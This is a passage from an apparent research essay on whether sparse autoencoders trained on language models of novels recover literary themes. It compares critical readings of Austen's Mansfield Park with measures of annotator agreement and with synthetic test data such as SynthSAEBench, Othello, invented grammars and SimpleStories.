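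Suppose 30 per cent of Elizabeth Gaskell's passages concern factories, compared with 2 per cent of the passages by each of nine other novelists. Each author contributes the same number of passages. A latent that is active on every factory passage and nowhere else responds to factories regardless of author, yet 62.5 per cent of the passages that activate it will be by Gaskell (0.30 / (0.30 + 9 × 0.02)), although she wrote only 10 per cent of the corpus. A researcher looking for authorial style could therefore mistake it for a latent for Gaskell's style, and one looking for themes could make the opposite mistake.

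Dividing the passages by both author and subject would distinguish them:

| | Gaskell, factories | Gaskell, other subjects | Other authors, factories | Other authors, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory latent | Active | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Gaskell latent | Active | Active | Silent | Silent |

The two middle columns contain all the useful evidence. If no other author in the corpus wrote about factories, one of these columns is empty, though Gaskell's passages on other subjects can still separate the two latents. If Gaskell also wrote only about factories, both columns are empty, and no analysis of these novels can separate her style from her subject. Real cases lie in between, and when a column has only a few passages, a single unusual chapter could decide the result.

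The Oz books come close to filling all four columns, since Baum and Thompson both wrote Oz books and books set elsewhere. Stropkay and colleagues list 14 Oz books by Baum and 13 by Thompson, about 1.5 million tokens in all. That is small for this purpose, but more than twice what each of their models was trained on. A researcher could train one language model and one SAE on most of these books, use the rest to find latents that separate the two writers, and then test those latents on the books set elsewhere. Latents that separate the writers only in the Oz books probably depend on Oz's characters and places, while those that also work elsewhere are better candidates for style. The latter should also identify Thompson as the writer of *The Royal Book of Oz*.

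## Comparison with literary criticism

No document settles what *Mansfield Park* is about, so when critics claim to know one of its themes, they mean that they can point to supporting passages and that other readers of those passages mostly agree. They also use "theme" for claims of very different strength. Critics agree that Austen wrote about marriage, but they still argue over whether she objected to fathers' power over it. A latent could track marriage without tracking any such objection.

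### Three accounts of Austen's politics

*Mansfield Park* (1814) divides critics more sharply than most of Austen's other novels. Its heroine, Fanny Price, grows up as a poor relation in the country house of her uncle, Sir Thomas Bertram, who also owns property in Antigua. Sir Thomas wants her to marry the wealthy Henry Crawford. She refuses, spends some unhappy weeks in her parents' crowded home in Portsmouth, and eventually marries her cousin Edmund.

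Marilyn Butler, who later reviewed Burrows's study of Austen's characters, argued in *Jane Austen and the War of Ideas* (1975) that the novels are politically conservative. She explained in a 1979 exchange of letters with Irvin Ehrenpreis in the *New York Review of Books* that her evidence was largely the shape of the novels' plots. In the 1790s, when Austen was learning to write, radical novelists told stories about victims of an unjust system, while conservatives wrote about sinners who needed correction. Austen chose the conservative kind of story. Ehrenpreis agreed that Austen's point of view was conservative but denied that she argued for the Tories. He thought Butler had confused what a novel teaches with what it takes for granted.

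Claudia Johnson's *Jane Austen: Women, Politics, and the Novel* (1988) presents Austen as a critic of patriarchy. The literary scholar Devoney Looser, quoted on the website Five Books, explains that Johnson's Austen sympathises with revolutionary writers such as Mary Wollstonecraft and keeps the politics of their arguments but drops the polemic. Susan Fraiman's *Jane Austen and Edward Said* (1995) gives a feminist reading of *Mansfield Park*. Fraiman argues that the novel's main conflict is Fanny's refusal to marry Henry, and that Sir Thomas's plans for Fanny and his daughter Maria amount to trading women for status.

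Fraiman was replying to Said's *Jane Austen and Empire* (1993), which connects the order of the English estate with the slave plantation that pays for it. When Sir Thomas returns from Antigua, he inspects his stables, dismisses a scene painter and burns copies of the play the young people were rehearsing. Said suggests that Sir Thomas ran his plantation the same way, and adds that nothing in the novel contradicts this. That is true, but the novel could not contradict it, because Austen never shows Sir Thomas in Antigua.

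These critics reach different conclusions, but all of them assume that marriage, money and rank are central to the book. Fraiman also accepts that Austen helped to make colonialism thinkable, and Said presents his reading as an addition to others. The main dispute is whether Austen approves of Sir Thomas's authority. Said believes that she endorses it, and Fraiman believes that she exposes its corruption. Mahran and Simbeck's list of eleven concepts includes marriage, wealth and class, but has no concept for Austen's attitude to any of them.

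Critics can also get facts about a novel wrong. Fraiman points out that Said, writing about *Mansfield Park*, calls Maria Bertram "Lydia" and describes Fanny as the heir to Mansfield, although she ends the novel in the parsonage next door. Where the text settles a question, researchers should take their answer from the text rather than from a critic.

### What a detector tied to words would miss

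In Portsmouth, Fanny remembers Mansfield as a place with "no sounds of contention, no raised voice, no abrupt bursts, no tread of violence", where everyone's feelings mattered. In her memory, if tenderness was ever missing, "good sense and good breeding supplied its place", and her aunt Norris's unkindness was "as a drop of water to the ocean" compared with the noise of her parents' house.

A method that ignores word order would probably classify this passage as being about quarrelling, because it contains "contention" and "violence". A language model can take account of the word "no", so it might have a latent for domestic peace that is active here. That latent would match what the sentences state but could still misrepresent Mansfield, because Austen is using free indirect speech. The narrator gives a character's thoughts without adding "she thought", so the reader has to work out whose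 opinion it is.

Fraiman considers the passage extremely ironic. She notices that the confident list of negatives gives way to an "if", and that the comparison with a drop of water is too stale for Austen's narrator. Most of her case comes from the preceding three hundred pages, in which the household is full of jealousy and Fanny suffers most from it. Said reads the Portsmouth chapters as sincere. He quotes a nearby passage in which Fanny misses the "propriety" of her uncle's house, and thinks it expresses Austen's own view that people think and behave better in larger, well-run spaces.

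The words alone don't show whether the passage is sincere or ironic. The same passage could appear unchanged in a novel where the Bertrams had always treated Fanny kindly, and there it would be sincere. Any method that used only the passage would give the same result for both novels. Mahran and Simbeck's later model takes a short input, so it would have to rely on whatever it had stored about Mrs Norris during training. A researcher who found a possible irony latent could replace Mrs Norris's name with that of a kind aunt, such as Mrs Gardiner from *Pride and Prejudice*. The latent should then become less active. If it doesn't, it may be responding to the run of negatives.

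Mahran and Simbeck observe that Austen's social themes emerge through tone, dialogue and relationships between characters, which are hard to reproduce in a test prompt.

Austen also creates meaning by leaving things out. Fanny asks Sir Thomas about the slave trade one evening, and the next day she tells Edmund that "there was such a dead silence". Said takes the silence to mean that the Bertrams' world and the plantation have no common language. Brian Southam, in *The Silence of the Bertrams* (1995), thinks the family is uncomfortable about living on the proceeds of slavery. Fraiman thinks Austen is deliberately rebuking the household, and that slavery stands for the way Sir Thomas treats women. Fanny says her cousins did not seem interested. Edmund says his father would have liked more questions, which counts against the idea that Sir Thomas was embarrassed.

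A latent for "silence" could be active on this conversation and fit all four explanations equally well. A language model predicts what comes next, so its predictions might reflect that a question went unanswered. But the reasons for expecting a planter's family to have something to say about slavery come from history, most of which Austen left out of the novel.

An SAE also has very little text on the subject to learn from. Said counts at most half a dozen references to Antigua in the novel. The corpus for the Austen version of Mahran and Simbeck's experiment has 740,186 words, so Antigua comes up at most about once in every 123,000. If SAEs recover common features first, as Peng and colleagues argue, one of the most discussed subjects in modern Austen criticism would be among the last to appear in an SAE's dictionary.

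### How often readers agree

In *The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation* (2017), Evelyn Gius and Janina Jacke sort disagreements between literary annotators by cause. Some come from careless reading or vague definitions, and annotators can resolve these by discussing them or improving the instructions. Others remain because the text supports more than one reading, and Gius and Jacke think researchers should preserve them.

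Gius also helped organise a competition on judging whether stories are alike, *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026). Twelve experienced annotators read short plot summaries from Wikipedia, three at a time, and chose which of two stories was more like the third. They were told to consider the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme, and to ignore details such as names and settings. In one training example, someone loses a purse and a stranger returns it. The better match is a story in which a stranger returns a lost ring, and the worse one is about a man who finds his own backpack.

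Two annotators judged each of 1,237 groups and agreed on 831 of them, or 67 per cent. Since they would often agree by chance, Hatzel and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which for two annotators is approximately

α = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the share of cases on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was 0.33. Two competing teams had people judge small samples again and got almost the same figure (0.31 and 0.32). The task was unusually hard, because the organisers kept only groups on which two language models had disagreed. For comparison, they cite a 2022 study by Ehrmanntraut and colleagues in which alpha ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 for different kinds of similarity between texts.

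The annotators also ticked the aspects that had significantly influenced each choice. They ticked abstract theme 98.6 per cent of the time, so they nearly always agreed that it mattered. Alpha for theme was only 0.05 because chance alone would produce agreement in about 97 per cent of cases, and the observed agreement was barely higher. This alpha does not measure whether the annotators had the same theme in mind.

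Disagreement limits the score that any method can earn. Suppose that a method is right on a share q of yes-or-no questions, that the labels are right on a share r, and that the two make mistakes independently. The method then matches the labels on this share of questions:

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

A perfect method matches the reference labels only as often as those labels are right. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator is right 78 per cent of the time and that the final labels are right at most 89 per cent of the time, so even a perfect method would be expected to score no more than about 89 per cent.

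The winning system scored 78 per cent, which was described as roughly level with a single annotator. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the annotator's accuracy was estimated against the correct answers, while the system was scored against imperfect labels. Under the formula, a system that scores 78 per cent would be right about 86 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since ambiguous stories are likely to mislead people and systems in the same way.

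The limit is much lower for rare themes scored by average precision (AP). Suppose that 5 per cent of passages concern marrying for money. A reader marks 80 per cent of those passages and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the rest. This reader is right about 97 per cent of passages, and two such readers would have an alpha of about 0.52, well within the range that Ehrmanntraut and colleagues found. Yet a latent that was active on exactly the right passages would have an AP of only 0.56 against this reader's marks. The marks cover 5.9 per cent of all passages. The latent finds 68 per cent of them with a precision of 0.8, and the remaining 32 per cent come in at a precision of 0.059:

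0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.059 ≈ 0.56

More readers would help with the mistakes and vague instructions that Gius and Jacke want annotators to fix. If five readers are each right 78 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 93 per cent of the time. A vote would not settle the argument between Said and Fraiman, because it would only show which reading was more popular among those readers.

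### Gender in 104,000 works of fiction

Some claims in literary criticism are precise enough to check by counting. In *Desire and Domestic Fiction* (1987), Nancy Armstrong argued that inner life in the novel at first belonged to women, and that male characters gained comparable psychological depth only later. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) examined 104,000 works, mostly from 1780 to 2007, and found a pattern that fits this claim.

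They used a program called BookNLP to identify characters and collect the words attached to each one, such as the verbs they perform and the things they possess. They removed names and openly gendered words such as "wife" and "girlhood". For each decade, they then trained classifiers on samples of 800 male and 800 female characters, typically with about 54 words each, and tested how well the remaining words predicted gender. Accuracy peaked at about 76 per cent in the mid-nineteenth century and fell to about 66 per cent by the early twenty-first. For comparison, they also tried to predict the author's gender from a single character and were right 57 per cent of the time.

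Nineteenth-century novelists mentioned hearts, tears and sighs more often when describing women, but also "mind" and "spirits". They used "passion" more often for men. Early in the century, they associated houses and countries with men, and chambers and apartments with women. These word counts do not test Armstrong's explanation that novelists used women's feelings to imagine a society held together without force.

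These associations would make a better test of a "female" latent than a prompt such as "The girl". A researcher could hide the character's gender and compare the latent's activation on "the visitor's spirits" and "the visitor's country". If the latent only detects feminine pronouns and titles, it should not activate on either phrase. A latent that reflects how the period's novelists imagined women should be somewhat more active on the first. The researcher should first count these words in the training novels, because the associations may be weaker there. Mahran and Simbeck used only books by women, and Underwood and colleagues found the genders about 2.5 percentage points harder to tell apart in women's fiction. Their firmest result, the long decline after 1840, can't be tested on Austen because her novels were written earlier.

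### Da's case against computational criticism

The literary scholar Nan Z. Da doubts that counting words can tell critics much. In *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019), Da examined a selection of published work and concluded that "what is robust is obvious" while "what is not obvious is not robust". In Critical Inquiry's *Computational Literary Studies* (2019), an online forum about the article, Da added that results that confirm or refute existing knowledge are "tautological at best, merely superficial at worst".

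The literary test is meant to teach researchers about the SAE and not about Austen, so Da's objection to confirming existing knowledge does not generally rule it out. People check a thermometer in boiling water because they already know the temperature, and an obvious, robust fact about a novel is useful in the same way. Da's objection still applies when a method could hardly have failed. For example, an SAE's linking "His wife" with marriage is weak evidence that the method works, because the word "wife" already implies marriage.

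One dispute in the forum concerned a classifier that Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So had built to separate English haiku from other poems. Da tried it on translated Chinese couplets and on Japanese poems older than the haiku, and reported that it misclassified short poems with similar keywords as haiku. Long and So replied that the comparison ignored the history of the form. They have a point about literary history, but Da's procedure is a sound way to test a detector. The couplets are hard negatives for the classifier, just as marriages for love and losses at cards are for a latent about marrying for money.

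Da also objected that removing one document in a hundred changed the topics in a topic model. Underwood answered that critics mostly use topic models to explore, and that they know the results vary. Mark Algee-Hewitt similarly defended his own study, which rearranged a collection of texts around the language of a single novel. He said that such a rearrangement is neither right nor wrong. These are good defences of exploration, but they make the results less suitable for judging an SAE, because a latent that doesn't match them isn't necessarily wrong.

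Da's general verdict on the field is less well supported. Andrew Piper complained that Da chose fourteen articles without explaining why, whereas a well-known project to repeat psychology experiments had used a hundred studies published in three journals in a single year. Da also admitted several errors, including misdescribing the comparison group in one of Underwood's studies. The article therefore cannot show how common these faults are, although each is worth checking for in work on SAEs.

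Da (2020), in *Critical Response III. On EDA, Complexity, and Redundancy*, argued that the measurements themselves are often poor proxies for things like character or metaphor. Da suggests that word clouds can pass for themes because they look like the work of critics who trace a group of words through literary history. Labelled latents can pass for themes for the same reason. If a latent responds to "ladyship" and "Sir", labelling it "class" may persuade a reader that it represents a theme, even if the two words alone would not.

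### From facts to interpretations

The table below lists findings about Austen, roughly from least to most disputed. If an SAE and its labels miss something in the first two rows, the researcher has good reason to look for a fault in the SAE, the labels or the language model. A miss in later rows is less informative, because a small model may never have learned the connection. In the last row, neither a match nor a miss is informative.

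| Kind of finding | Example | What a match would show |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the text | Sir Thomas Bertram owns property in Antigua | The dictionary preserves information about particular names and words, which a word count would also do |
| Subjects that critics of all kinds recognise | Marriage, money and rank | The latent follows a subject, provided that it responds to passages without the usual words and ignores near misses |
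| Patterns that researchers have counted | In fiction of the period, "heart" and "mind" go with women more often than with men | The latent reflects associations that go beyond pronouns and titles, and a count in the same novels can confirm them |
| Motives that readers rarely dispute | Charlotte Lucas marries Mr Collins for a comfortable home | The model connects a choice with the reason for it, provided that the test scenes use similar words and differ in motive |
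| Irony that readers rarely dispute | The opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, about rich single men needing wives | The latent distinguishes what a sentence states from what Austen means by it, provided that it stays silent on sincere sentences in the same style |
| Contested interpretations | Whether Austen approves of Sir Thomas's authority | The latent resembles one critic's reading, but the opposite result would have resembled another's |

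## Test data whose true features are known

When a latent does not match Said's reading of *Mansfield Park*, nobody can tell whether the latent or the reading is wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by using test data with known answers. They have tried artificial activation vectors, a language model with unusually simple parts, board games, invented grammars and children's stories written to order. The known answers tend to become less complete as the data become more like literature.

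### Planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a language model altogether. Their program, which also supplied the synthetic activations for Chanin's audit, makes each activation vector as follows:

1. Decide which of 16,384 features are active.
2. Draw a strength for each active feature.
3. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, then add up the results and a fixed offset.

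In symbols, a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is inactive) and b is the offset. About 34 features are active at a time. An SAE trains on the vectors without access to the directions, and the researchers then check how many of the directions it has found. Each vector has 768 entries, or one for about every 21 features, so the directions have to overlap. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

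Features in a real model don't occur independently, and the first step imitates this in two ways. The program draws a number from a bell curve for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.64 for a feature that should be active 5 per cent of the time. If the numbers for two features are positively correlated, the features will often appear together, without either becoming more common. The program also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees, much as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only when its parent is, and never at the same time as a sibling.

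Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect any real language model to have more features than an SAE has latents. They measure recovery in two ways. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair latents with features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, and average the cosine similarity of the pairs. For F1, they treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector of the feature closest to it:

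F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active in 100 vectors, and its latent is active in 120, including 88 of those 100. The latent's precision is 0.73, its recall is 0.88 and its F1 is 0.80. A latent can have a high cosine similarity and a low F1 if it points in the right direction but is active on the wrong vectors.

| Type of SAE | How it chooses active latents | Reconstruction | Recovery |
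|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | One at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next | Best | Poor |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a batch of vectors | Middling | Middling |
| JumpReLU | Keeps values above a learned threshold | Middling | Middling |
| Matryoshka | Like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the vector without the rest | Poor | Best, with F1 up to 0.88 |

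Ranking these SAEs by reconstruction would almost reverse their order of merit. Mahran and Simbeck judged their dictionaries by reconstruction alone, so readers can tell little from their figures about how many of the model's features the dictionaries recovered.

Further experiments suggest why reconstruction and feature recovery diverge. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so the directions overlapped more, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors better but recovered the features worse. These SAEs apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to describe the vectors. Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction for most types of SAE and slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents were blending features that occur together.

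The vectors did contain the information, since probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels, detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974. The probes outperformed the SAEs partly because each probe had a threshold tuned to its feature, while an SAE latent counted as active at any value above zero.

### The lower-bound argument

In SynthSAEBench, each activation is constructed as a sum of a few feature directions, exactly as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe it as a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where the assumption may hold only approximately. The failure also cannot be attributed to the features not being directions.

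Success on such data would prove much less, because some features of real models may occupy curved surfaces instead of single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may also contain phenomena nobody has thought to include, and they had to guess how many features to plant and how strongly to correlate them.

The argument from failure assumes that the benchmark is easier than a real model, but it may be harder in one respect. The researchers calculate that trillions of random directions in the wide vectors of a modern language model would overlap less than these 16,384 do in 768 dimensions. An SAE could therefore fail on the benchmark because its features are more crowded than those in a large model. This objection matters less for a small literary model. Overlap shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the same number of features in Mahran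 and Simbeck's 896 dimensions would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.14.

The small dictionary also puts the SAEs at a disadvantage. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing features, even if a larger one would have kept them apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that dictionaries for real models are too small as well, so a good SAE should work despite this. They can also point out that several patterns in their results match those on real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, and probes outperform SAEs.

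### Which scores track recovery

Chanin used the planted features to test the scores researchers rely on when they don't know the true features. He trained 35 SAEs, five types at seven levels of sparsity, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC. The correlation is 1 if the score puts the SAEs in the same order as MCC and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a handful of latents. Some of Chanin's tasks used single features and others used combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", because a concept that people find simple may not be a single feature in the model. For example, a model might represent "the letter L" with separate features for capital L and lower-case l.

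Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that most affect one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a false association, for instance because every doctor in its training data was a man. It removes the latents for the misleading attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

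| Score | Correlation with MCC, few latents | Correlation with MCC, many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 0.48 (1 latent) | 0.87 (16 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |

TPP does not reliably track MCC, though its design would suit a literary test. A researcher could train probes for marriage, wealth and duty, remove the latents that matter most to the marriage probe, and see whether the other two still work. At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP has no relationship with MCC. It tracks MCC better at 500, but the fall during training that Chanin found on a real model occurred at every setting from 50 latents upwards. TPP also correlated more strongly with MCC on tasks about features too rare for the dictionary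 to include, where a sound score should show no relationship.

Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR at 10 latents than the perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions, so SCR is less reliable there than its otherwise respectable results suggest.

Sparse probing is the best of the three, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so an SAE that passes such an easy test may still have a mediocre dictionary.

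These results matter for novels because a theme is more likely to be a combination of features than a single one. For combinations, the sparse probing score tracked recovery much better with 16 latents, but Mahran and Simbeck scored one latent at a time, which is closest to sparse probing with a single latent. The number of tasks probably matters too, since the most reliable score in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, where the original has five. A literary test would therefore do better with many narrow themes than with eleven broad concepts.

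### A language model with known units

Planted features have no meaning, so they cannot show whether an SAE finds the units a model uses to process language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina had already tested SAEs on synthetic activations. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), they built a language model whose true features are known and trained it on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories. Each of its five layers contains a block of 8,192 neurons that processes one token at a time, keeps the eight most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. The block's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

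The researchers trained a top-k SAE on the output of the middle layer's block. They gave it 8,192 latents and let eight be active at once, so the dictionary's size and sparsity exactly matched the true values. The SAE reconstructed the output well, with a normalised error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the nearest direction in its dictionary was only 0.465. In a space of this size, 8,192 random directions would average about 0.24.

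A transcoder did much better, at 0.709. It has the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the block's output from the block's input. Korznikov and colleagues think this prevents it from learning directions that help with reconstruction but that the block doesn't use. The transcoder also did better at other levels of sparsity and with two other ways of choosing latents. Nobody seems to have trained transcoders on a model of the 37 novels, and this result is a good reason to try.

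The answer key depends on the neurons being the right units, and the evidence for this is good but incomplete. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of them and used the descriptions to sort unseen passages with 86.6 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and guessing would give 50. One neuron responds to the moral lesson at the end of a story, which is fairly close to something a critic would discuss, but most respond to word patterns, characters' states and simple conventions. The key also covers only the output of these blocks. Mahran and Simbeck's SAEs work on the running total that passes from layer to layer, which has no such list of components even in this model.

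### Chess and Othello

In board games, the known features belong to the game that produced the data rather than to the model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a language model that learned Othello from lists of moves.

In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, capturing the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, so any information it had about the position had to come from the moves.

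*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test of SAEs, using one model trained on 20 million random Othello games and another on 16 million human chess games. The answer key lists every combination of piece and square, such as "there is a knight on f3", for a total of 128 properties in Othello and 768 in chess. Coverage is the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the whole position can be recovered from all the latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time about some property.

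| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the trained models represent the board almost perfectly, so the low coverage must come from the dictionaries. The much higher reconstruction scores suggest that the missing information is spread over several latents. A latent might respond to a common arrangement of pieces that includes a knight on f3, but not to other arrangements with a knight there. A literary theme could also be spread over several latents, each responding to the theme only in certain contexts.

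Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, but comparing them with the answer key also showed that the larger ones captured more of the board. The key covers only the properties that Karvonen and colleagues listed, and they warn that their scores depend on their preconceptions about which properties matter.

Othello also imitates language poorly in how often its features are active. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a far higher rate in an Othello model than in language models. This is unsurprising, because 64 of the 128 properties are true at once on a full board. SAEs are designed for data in which only a few features are active at a time, so the lower-bound argument doesn't apply to a failure on Othello. Chess is closer to language, since at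 most 32 of its 768 properties can be true at once. Researchers still use Othello models, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses one to study the detection of rule violations.

### Invented grammars

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) generated training data from three sets of rules: one for matching brackets, one for arithmetic expressions, and one for simple English sentences with a subject, verb and object. Small models trained on each kind of data followed its rules more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained SAEs with many settings and looked for latents that matched the rules.

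Several latents matched the data's known features well. In the arithmetic model, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. The English model had latents for every part of speech.

Small changes in training could ruin an SAE, though. Menon and colleagues replaced the English model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how often the output was still grammatical. The average was 92 per cent for top-k SAEs that left the activations at their original scale, but 0.4 per cent when the SAE rescaled both its input and its reconstruction. Mahran and Simbeck used only one set of training choices, so those choices could explain any theme their SAEs missed.

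Changing the matching latents also had no visible effect on the models' output. In the invented English, only a noun can follow an adjective, so turning up the adjective latent should produce more nouns. Menon and colleagues set this latent to ten values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the mix of words hardly changed. Changing the arithmetic latent had just as little effect. Other latents may have held the same information and compensated for the change. But the experiment shows that a latent can match a known rule without controlling the behaviour the rule describes.

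Menon and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards latents for changing the output in a predictable way. This produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had the expected effects, although strong changes made the sentences ungrammatical. The method did not work for brackets or arithmetic. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) tested several types of SAE on the same English grammar and found that all but one had latents that were active together across different parts of speech. The SAEs therefore did not reliably learn a separate group of latents for each word class, even though the language was tiny and all its word classes were known.

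### Stories written to order

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) built a dataset closer to literature in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They used GPT-4o-mini to write about two million short stories in English and as many in Japanese. Each prompt specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, and each story is labeled with these instructions. Their sample prompt is for stories about responsibility that include secret societies, in a lyric style and ideally with inner monologue.

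To check the labels, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 200 finished stories and the full list of options, and asked it to work out what the prompts had specified. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that all options are equally common.

| Label | Number of options | Judge correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 48 | 49% | 2.1% |
| Theme | 63 | 22.5% | 1.6% |
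| Narrative feature | 26 | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| Style | 23 | 14.5% | 4.3% |

The judge did far better than chance on themes but still missed more than three in four. Most of the theme labels could still be right, because the options overlap. A story about a girl who reaches a mountaintop on her third attempt could fit courage, hardship, perseverance, resilience or overcoming. Finke and colleagues made no special effort to improve the judge, so they treat the figures as a lower limit on the quality of the labels.

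The theme labels in SimpleStories are certain only as a record of what GPT-4o-mini was told to write about. If the model was given the theme "betrayal" but wrote a story about friendship, a latent that correctly detected friendship would be marked wrong. The labels are therefore ground truth for the prompts but only a reference standard for the stories, which makes them more like themes assigned by literary critics than like planted features.

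Finke and colleagues also trained small language models, with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters, on the stories, then trained probes to read the labels from the models' activations. The probes beat the judge by a significant margin for all but the smallest model. When the researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, the probes kept only about 40 per cent of their accuracy, so much of the information they used came from the model's training.

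The probes had an advantage over the judge because they learned from about 250,000 labelled stories, while the judge had no examples. They may have picked up patterns in GPT-4o-mini's writing that no reader would call a theme, such as a word it often uses in stories about courage. Still, the result suggests that even a model much smaller than Mahran and Simbeck's can learn something about themes if it has enough text. The English stories contain about 450 million words, roughly 75 times as many as the 37 novels.

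No published study seems to have trained SAEs on the SimpleStories models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with SAEs on a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, but those stories have no theme labels. SimpleStories would allow a much better test because a generator, unlike a closed corpus, can supply any combination of theme and topic. A researcher could check whether a latent for courage activates on stories about both brave pirates and brave gardeners, but not on stories about pirates who are only looking for treasure.

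### How the novels compare

| Test data | What is certain | Realism | Amount of data | Could a labelling model already know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | Every feature, and when it is active | Vectors without language | Unlimited | No, there is no text |
| Sparse Transformer | The vectors that make up each block's output | A working language model, but simple stories | 4.9 billion tokens of training | Possibly, since TinyStories is public |
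| Chess and Othello | The position on the board | Real or random games with fixed rules | 16 million and 20 million games | It hardly matters, since a program can check the position |
| Invented grammars | The rules and every word's role | Artificial sentences | Unlimited | Not the sentences, though it knows the parts of speech |
| SimpleStories | The instructions for each story | Simple machine-written prose | About 2 million stories in English | Possibly, but researchers can generate new ones |
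| The 37 novels | The wording and the facts of the plot | Novels by people, for readers | 7.6 million tokens | Almost certainly |

The novels have the strongest claim to realism. Their themes develop over hundreds of pages, and nobody chose them from a list of 63. SimpleStories averages 225 words per story, and "took a deep breath" appears in more than 7 per cent of them. But Mahran and Simbeck trained their SAEs on the activations for separate sentences of no more than sixty words, so the model never had the rest of a scene as context. A literary test would need much longer passages to benefit from the novels' realism.

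The other test data can also help interpret a literary result. A researcher could train SAEs with the same settings on a SimpleStories model and on a model of the novels. If the SimpleStories SAEs missed even simple topics such as pirates or dinosaurs, a missed theme in Austen would be unsurprising. If the SAEs recovered the topics and many of the themes in SimpleStories but almost none of the themes in the novels, the settings would be a less likely cause of the failure, and the researcher could focus on whether the literary model had learned the themes at all.

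## Controls: untrained models, random dictionaries, repeated runs and probes

Suppose an SAE trained on a model of the 37 novels has a latent that is active on "the girl" and "his wife", and a labelling model gives it the label "female". That label fits both phrases whether the latent represents that the person mentioned is female or only detects a few words. Comparing the latent with a null model, in which the thing to be detected is absent, can help distinguish these possibilities. If the null model gets the same score, the score is not evidence for the label. Mahran and Simbeck made no such comparison.

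### Untrained models

A network with random weights has learned nothing about women or marriage, so whatever an SAE finds in it must come from the text or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

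| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Initial | It has the weights from before any training |
| Fully randomised | Noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original |
| Randomised except embeddings | As above, but it keeps the trained vectors for individual tokens |
| Noise control | It keeps the trained weights, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

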